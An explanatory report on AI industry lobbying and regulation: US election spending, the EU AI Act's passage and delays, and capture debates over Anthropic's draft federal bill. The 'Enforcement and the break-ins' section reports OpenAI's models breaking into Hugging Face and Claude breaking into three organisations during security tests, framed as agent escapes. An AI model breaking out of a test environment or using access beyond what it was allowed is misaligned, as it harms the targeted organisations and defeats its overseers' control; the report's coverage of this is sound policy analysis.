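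Candidates in seemingly safe seats did not always win, either. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* treated three Republicans whom Leading the Future had helped through their primaries as near-certain members of Congress. One of them, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

The race in which AI money is most likely to have changed the result is Valerie Foushee's Democratic primary in North Carolina in March. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Public First spent $1.6 million to help her keep her seat, and she led by just over 1,000 votes the day after the primary. In a contest that close, many other factors could also have decided it.

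### What the winners may do

Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours tighter rules on political money, told Scripps News that the AI spending would "absolutely" pay off once the new Congress starts work. Kalla and Broockman's experiment partly supports this, as congressional offices gave donors more meetings with senior people. An AI company that mainly wants to stop a bill also needs less support than the crypto industry did, because a Senate minority large enough to sustain a filibuster can block the bill.

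Candidates have no obligation to support the policies their funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, now calls for federal guardrails on AI.

In other cases the money went to candidates who already agreed with the donors. American Mission put $260,000 behind Jay Obernolte in late May, days before he and Trahan released their draft bill. He had been working on federal preemption long before then, so the money at most rewarded an ally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

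Public First will also have allies in the House, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, one of the sponsors of Colorado's original AI law. Both already had strong views on AI regulation, so Public First did not need its spending to persuade them.

### What voters thought about AI

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* gives state figures of 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, which Gold cites, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

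However, few people vote mainly on AI. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11. Yet in the Ohio exit poll, 55% of voters called it a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues major factors but name only one as the most important. A candidate is therefore unlikely to win or lose on AI alone, but may not want to seem close to the industry.

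Many of these questions also treat "AI and data centres" as one issue, though the concerns differ. Opponents of a data centre usually worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, while supporters of a frontier safety law worry about what a model might do, wherever it runs. Voters approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures, but 21 of those were in Ohio, and they ranged from bans to zoning rules. None of the measures covered whether companies should test their models or report incidents.

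The two complaints can still help each other. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more frightened of voters than of AI spending. If he is right, anger about data centres makes it harder for legislators to vote with the companies on anything. But members can also take the easier course of backing a moratorium on data centres, which local voters will notice, and never vote to require audits or incident reports.

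## How did the European Union pass binding AI rules, and what did lobbying change?

The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for frontier developers have applied since August 2025. In late 2023, three governments, lobbied by their AI startups, nearly removed those rules, which survived in a narrower form. A later campaign delayed other parts of the Act until 2027 and 2028.

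### How the EU makes a law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but in the EU only the European Commission, its executive, can formally propose a law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, in which ministers represent the 27 national governments. These two bodies work roughly like the House and the Senate.

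The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, each agree on their own version of a law. Their negotiators then meet behind closed doors in sessions called trilogues, with Commission officials as mediators. The result needs a majority in Parliament and, in the Council, the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No president can veto it afterwards. The Commission then issues guidelines and oversees codes of practice, and private standards bodies write technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply.

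| Stage | Dates for the AI Act | Where lobbyists come in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | Consultations, expert groups and meetings with officials |
| Council and Parliament positions | December 2022 and June 2023 | National ministries, and the members of Parliament (MEPs) who draft amendments |
| Trilogues | June to December 2023 | National governments, and anyone who can get hold of the drafts |
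| Final votes | March and May 2024 | Very little, because the text is settled |
| Codes, guidance and standards | From 2024 | Drafting workshops and standards committees |

*Demystifying* appeared too early to cover the lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) reports that technology companies pressed the Commission during drafting to let developers of high-risk AI assess themselves. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and supplies much of the evidence on this law. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying, points out that each EU institution has to be lobbied differently. National governments are especially useful to lobby because they help write the Council's position and then defend it in the trilogues, so a company can change an EU law by lobbying in Paris or Berlin.

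### Adding the rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which developers build without any one use in mind.

The Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out how. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

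Parliament settled on a separate set of duties, in a new Article 28b, for what it called foundation models. Two committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament approved it in June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, as IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* reported. (The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

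By October, negotiators were discussing tiered rules, with independent auditors checking the most capable models. Then France, Germany and Italy changed their minds. At a meeting of Council officials on 9 November, they opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left two hours early (Tech Policy Press, *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*). Kai Zenner, who advised Voss, later told the IAPP that he had left the room thinking the law's chance of passing was "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

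The three governments then wrote a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the three versions.

| | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | The three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
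| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing risk | Every developer must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | No duty | Required only for models with "systemic risk" |
| Documentation | Required | A "model card" describing abilities and limits | Required |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
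| Independent experts | Involved in assessing models | A governance body could check the model cards | Not required |
| Incident reports | Not required for these models | Not mentioned | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) complained that the deal had deleted most of Parliament's binding duties and left only transparency rules. That criticism is fair for smaller models, but developers above the threshold still have to test their models, reduce the risks and report incidents. Parliament's draft had not required incident reports. The deal therefore reduced the number of companies with serious duties much more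 than it reduced the duties of the largest companies.

Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. All 27 governments approved it on 21 May, as Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The best evidence that lobbying mattered concerns two small European companies. One was Mistral, a French startup founded in spring 2023 that had 22 employees. Within about two months it had met Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission department responsible for the Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Macron. In 2022, while still in government, O had said "we need more regulation". By 2023 he was arguing that the rules for foundation models would in practice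 prevent Europe from having its own models.

The German startup Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with Chancellor Scholz, ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. The three governments made the same argument in their joint paper.

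Fortune (2023) attributed the governments' position to their wish to see national AI companies succeed. Microsoft and OpenAI had been arguing for months that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and the Commission's original proposal rested on much the same idea. But France and Germany had both voted for the Council's 2022 position, which covered general-purpose AI. They turned against such rules only once each had a promising company that the rules might affect, which suggests that the companies' interests mattered more than any principle about regulating uses.

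The startups didn't get all they wanted, because the final Act has binding duties and fines. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier tier. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. People involved in the negotiations told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. That doesn't show the companies had arranged it, since they would have gained from Mistral's lobbying either way.

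### What the American companies asked for

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records that Time obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they worried the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself". OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.

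Parliament's June 2023 text didn't contain the amendment. Perrigo calls this the final text, but it was Parliament's opening position for the trilogues. The paper shows that OpenAI was privately asking for lighter rules while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation, though the two are compatible if he wanted regulation of a different kind. That doesn't show that the paper changed the law. Google and Microsoft wanted much the same thing, as did Voss and other conservatives, and OpenAI ended up with more duties than the Commission had proposed in 2021.

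Documents from the Swedish government, published with Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), are more useful because they list specific requests that a reader can check against the final law. Meta's 134-page *AI Act Position* (2023) copies the negotiators' four-column layout and puts Meta's suggested wording where the agreed text would go. Meta, Google and Microsoft asked negotiators to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and Google also asked them to reject a special tier for advanced models. Neither request succeeded.

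Microsoft got more of what it asked for. In September it asked for references to independent experts to be removed, and the final Act doesn't require independent experts. It also asked for an exemption for models that are not on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. However, the Council's 2022 text already had an exemption for research, so the idea didn't start with Microsoft. The US government also lobbied on this issue, suggesting in August 2023 that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

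Microsoft argued in a new paper, sent to governments on 13 October 2023, that the law should cover only the most capable models. The press first reported the negotiators' plan for tiers four days later. Microsoft almost certainly knew about the closed talks, though a government could easily have told it.

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings about AI in 2023, up to mid-October. MEPs recorded 277, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The organisation later put industry's share of the Commission meetings in 2023 at 78%, lower than these counts imply.

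The meeting counts measure access, not influence. They don't record what anyone said, and there is no agreed standard for how large industry's share of meetings should be when a law mostly regulates companies. Of the MEPs' 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament's June vote, in which it still adopted the strictest of the three versions. The counts also leave out meetings with national governments, where the most effective lobbying seems to have happened.

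*Interest Group Success in the European Union* provides the best general evidence on whose lobbying succeeds in the EU. It compared the positions of more than 1,000 groups and companies on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful than citizen groups overall, but it did better where few groups disagreed or where Parliament had a limited role. This suggests that companies would be more successful after a law has passed, when the Commission and standards bodies fill in the details.

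### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models in a few paragraphs. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft of the EU's AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that tech companies had succeeded in weakening the Code.

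The final Code, published in July 2025, is still stricter than California's law in several ways. Developers of models with systemic risk must write a safety framework that covers four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must normally let independent outsiders test their models, which restores some of what the 2023 deal removed. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, while California requires a report of such a theft only if it hurts someone.

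OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### The campaign for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August.

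In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules after all, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay was "not about backing down" and that the standards companies needed were not ready, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentions lobbying by American and European companies and complaints from Washington.

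Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package article by article with companies' lobbying papers and found many similarities, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). Similar wording doesn't show who persuaded whom, and the Commission's explanation was at least partly true. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* quotes Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer who thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet.

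An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large companies dominated the committees writing the standards, partly by sending consultants who didn't have to name their clients. If that is right, the regulated companies had a large part in the unfinished work that led to the delay. Nobody has produced evidence that they held it up deliberately.

Talks on the package stalled in spring 2026 over AI inside industrial products. Siemens wanted to end "double regulation" of goods that already have safety rules, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed the push. Benifei objected that moving these goods entirely to their existing rules would break the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", as IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reported. The deal in May gave industry part of what it wanted by removing the overlap for machinery and letting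 the Commission limit the Act's requirements where other product rules already serve the same purpose.

Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*), and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The deadline is now December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and August 2028 for AI built into products.

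Parliament and the Council also restored two safeguards that the Commission had wanted to drop, including a duty to register systems that their makers consider exempt from the high-risk rules (De Smedt, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026). The new law bans apps that make fake nude images of real people and gives the Commission's AI Office more power over AI systems built on general-purpose models. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay campaign therefore postponed rules on everyday uses of AI but not those on frontier safety.

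### Enforcement and the break-ins

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. For a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The summer's hacking incidents are the first test of these powers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes Anthropic's incidents to a testing partner, which mistakenly gave the model real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. In October Virkkunen called a meeting of the EU's scientific panel on AI, and the AI Office then asked both companies for information. The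 Commission had their answers by 24 November.

In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that arise from development. No EU court has decided how the exemption and Article 55 apply together.

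### Why Brussels passed a law and Washington didn't

Voting rules explain less about why the Act passed than they seem to. In the final vote, 85% of the MEPs who took part were in favour, which would have met even the US Senate's 60% requirement. France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the Act with the support of one more government, because they have about 47% of the EU's population and a blocking minority needs only 35%.

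Control of the agenda probably mattered more. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so Parliament and the Council both had to respond to a single AI bill, whereas Congress had several. The Act was already well into the legislative process when ChatGPT made general-purpose models a public issue, so MEPs could add rules to it, as Congress had done with the 1962 drug bill.

The EU also avoided most of the American fight over preemption. The AI Act, a single-market law, both imposed duties on companies and gave them mostly uniform rules across all 27 countries. No country had a frontier safety law of its own to defend.

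Europe also had few frontier developers. Most of the cost fell on American companies, which have no voters in the EU, and the law nearly failed as soon as France and Germany had companies of their own to protect. This explanation fits the timing best. If it is right, the EU might have struggled to pass the same rules a few years later.

### Has the Act been worth it?

Many European businesses think the Act costs too much. In 2023, 150 companies signed an open letter, which O helped to organise, warning of disproportionate costs and a widening productivity gap with the United States. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus only delayed the rules without fixing this. Companies preparing for the old deadline had to spend money on rules that might change before they applied. But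 there is no good estimate of what the Act has cost so far, and the high-risk rules that worry most companies haven't taken effect.

More evidence supports the case that the Act is ineffective. The duties for frontier models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code. Neither the duties nor the Code prevented the break-ins. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone in July, and it didn't ask the companies for information until October.

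A year is a short time to judge a law whose enforcement powers are four months old. The Commission can legally demand an explanation, a power Congress has not given any American regulator. But the break-ins happened during testing, and if the courts read the research exemption broadly, the Act will not apply to a frontier model until its developer releases it, however dangerous the model is before then.

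## When AI companies support safety laws, do the rules protect the public or the companies?

Many safety rules protect both the public and the companies, and who gains more depends on the details. Anthropic is the most useful test case because it has publicly asked for binding rules and wrote its own federal bill in 2026. There is little evidence for some critics' accusation that it wants rules its rivals can't afford. There is more evidence that it wants to limit the government's power to switch off its models, a power it has good reason to fear.

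### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that Dickinson quotes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Governments can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or keeping prices high. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

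Stigler also studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect roads. The limits tended to be looser where farmers used many trucks and tighter where railways carried goods over short distances and so had the most to lose from trucking.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described a different route to the same result. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the laws because they removed the legal competition for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

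The Baptists in Yandle's story are sincere, and the law may achieve some of what they want. But they mostly care that a law passes, while the bootleggers care about its exact terms, such as whether it bans selling alcohol or drinking it. Companies that support an AI safety law will probably study its terms more closely than most other supporters do.

Stigler's theory predicts that large AI developers will ask for licences, duties with high fixed costs and a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. Yandle's predicts that safety laws will pass when safety groups and big developers both want them, and that the two will agree on the rules that cost the developers least. Philip Morris's support for tobacco regulation in 2009 fits both theories.

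So far Yandle's account fits AI better. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Legislators may also copy existing practice because it is known to work, so this doesn't prove the companies got their way.

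### What researchers mean by capture

The main study of regulatory capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy and how.

The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. This is nearly the opposite of Stigler's airline case, in which a strong regulator benefited existing firms. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most.

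| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious companies | 7 |
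| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many of the seventeen experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The experts all follow AI policy closely and may share the same assumptions. Still, the channel they mentioned most often matches what Leach found in the Senate hearings, where industry witnesses and senators described AI in much the same terms.

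Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a less obvious way for companies to benefit, through the safety technology itself. They argue that companies can use tools presented as protecting privacy, such as encryption and synthetic data, to move their handling of data outside the reach of existing law. Evaluations and alignment methods can bring legal advantages too. If a company designs the tests for dangerous models and a law then requires it to follow its own tests, the company has in effect written part of the law. SB 53 works this way, because each developer writes its own safety framework. Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, applies the general worry about regulatory capture directly to safety regulation.

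A company may sincerely support a rule that also benefits it. For example, a tool can protect privacy and also help its maker avoid a regulator. Companies with good and bad motives may ask for the same clause, so researchers have to look at what the rules do.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarised a framework for federal law. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's, but only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, secure their systems and hire independent evaluators. The government could block dangerous models, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

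The framework came eight days after a similar proposal from OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's version for giving much more detail on preemption than on how to measure risk or who would assess it.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it translated the June framework into legislative language. The bill would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

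The evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet the threshold in California's SB 53 (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would have to order it. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident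 reporting.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act has the same damage threshold as Anthropic's draft and differs mainly in who decides and how quickly. The table compares the two. Its column on Anthropic's draft relies partly on a reading by Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
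| --- | --- | --- |
| Who orders a halt | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When it takes effect | As soon as the company receives the order | When the judge rules |
| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk, backed by "adequate evidence" if the company asks for a hearing | An imminent risk that no other measure would prevent |
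| Whether costs to the developer count | Not listed as a factor | The judge must consider them |
| How long a first order lasts | Up to 45 days | Not reported |
| Internal use of a model | Covered | Covered |
| Other federal officials | Barred from restricting a model on the same ground | Barred from suspending models |
| Evaluators | Licensed by the government | Registered, with no licence |

Suppose an evaluator warns the Commerce Department that a model could help someone release a pathogen within days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that afternoon and defend the decision later. If the company challenged a final order in court, the judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until the department persuaded a judge to stop it.

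The delay could be short. Cimino compared the court process to the one for urgent workplace dangers, in which a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But thezvi argues that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while an AI catastrophe could be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

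Halting a model by mistake would also be expensive. A company earning $30 billion a year from one model would lose about $3.7 billion over 45 days, and its customers would lose a service they relied on. A law could limit both dangers by letting the department suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers a longer order. The FRONTIER Act allows a much longer suspension before ordinary court review, and Anthropic's draft allows none without a judge.

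Anthropic has direct experience of the government's power over AI companies. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* traces Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department to December 2025, when the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and courts have so far given conflicting rulings.

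The export-control order of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing its two newest models from everyone. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so it might not have prevented that order.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to give officials less discretion if they expected a president to abuse it. That risk is a better argument for court review than for requiring proof that nothing else would work, because a judge can check an official's motives with or without that requirement.

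### Too strict or too weak

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting startups. The next month Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

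Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that harming startups would make no sense because many of them are Anthropic customers. He also pointed to the company's support for SB 53, whose main requirements don't apply to small firms. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company wanted federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington to agree on them.

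When the draft bill leaked, Sacks objected that its lower threshold for a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The computing threshold alone would cover many more companies than California's does. But if the bill keeps the June framework's financial test, it would cover only companies that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on research. Few startups meet either condition.

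Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. State senator Scott Wiener said the draft did too little to protect the public, and Calvin wrote that passing it would leave people less protected than they are now. He was angriest about a clause that he read as stopping states from suspending dangerous models, even through their own courts. This mattered in practice because eight states were then suing OpenAI and asking courts to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

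Bullock was also surprised that the evaluators would need no government licence. In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that by that standard the draft should not override state laws, because it was weaker than the framework and, on some points, weaker than existing state laws.

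Cimino replied on 18 October that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law and was worth reconsidering, and that the draft preserved states' ordinary liability law. He promised clearer wording on preemption and new proposals on independent evaluators. The company was also studying how to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. He said the standard for blocking models must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

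Those replies answer many of the individual objections, but Bores's is harder to answer. Anthropic's draft included preemption and left out some protections. Even if it was an incomplete draft meant to start negotiations, Anthropic was offering to accept the trade on terms it had rejected in June.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, which is ambiguous evidence about whether it wants binding rules. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would make them all pause. So a company could sincerely want a mandatory pause and still refuse a voluntary one, or it could be using the absence of a law as an excuse. Anthropic's position on laws that would bind every company is better evidence.

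### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check who pays for a rule, whether it keeps out competitors, how officials would learn about danger, and which costly rules a company supports, but they can't observe the company's motives.

The direct costs of most current AI safety laws fall on the largest developers, which counts against Stigler's explanation. But the exemption for smaller companies means that a company faces new costs once it outgrows the exemption. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. A company with $400 million in revenue would pay nothing, one with $600 million would pay about 0.8% of its revenue, and one with $20 billion would pay 0.025%. The rule would protect startups but put a heavier burden, relative to revenue, on a growing challenger than on the market leader. A burden of under 1% of revenue is unlikely to decide which companies survive, but the most expensive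 duties could matter more.

Anthropic's financial test would also cover some companies that the FRONTIER Act's main duties would not, such as a laboratory with no sales that spends $1.2 billion a year on research. A small company that spent $200 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have some duties under the FRONTIER Act but might have none under Anthropic's framework. The framework is therefore stricter for the best-funded newcomers than for small ones.

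A requirement to get a licence before training models would be much stronger evidence of an attempt to bar entry. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act includes one, so a newcomer could start work without permission. Later amendments could make entry harder by lowering the financial thresholds or making open release illegal.

Dickinson thinks large technology companies will shape any rule written specifically for them, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm. General law is harder for one industry to capture. But it mostly takes effect after the harm is done, which is a serious weakness for accidents that could kill thousands of people.

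Regulators also need information that the company doesn't control. Under both bills, developers would choose and pay their evaluators, but the bills differ in what would happen to a lenient evaluator. Suppose five firms offer evaluations and one is known to be lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, every developer could hire that firm, and the stricter four would lose business until they relaxed their standards.

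The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry. It would also let the government revoke the licence of an evaluator that passed a model with inadequate safeguards, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, and members of the public could report incidents directly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says Congress's auditors would check every year whether the evaluators were still independent. These rules would give officials more ways to notice a company's omissions, though they don't guarantee good information. In Bullock's view, however, Anthropic's draft has better rules on evaluators' access to information. It would also employ evaluators continuously.

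A company's support for rules that hurt it is the hardest sign to interpret. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant it as a reason to distrust the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. But a rule can hurt a company without bankrupting it, and companies sometimes accept costs that their rivals will share.

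Anthropic has a mixed record by this measure. It opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and endorsed the California and Illinois laws, which apply to it. Amodei called for slower development in September, and the company's October draft would let a court stop it from using a dangerous model even internally. But Anthropic already publishes safety plans and model reports, so mandatory disclosure would require little extra work from it and might require more from less careful rivals.

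Anthropic has resisted rules that give officials discretion over its models. In 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a proposed state regulator from his bill and to limit penalties imposed before any harm occurred. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators, including majority leader John Thune, was close to proposing an AI safety bill but put it on hold over disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays anonymous sources who spoke to Punchbowl. The company reportedly wanted public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

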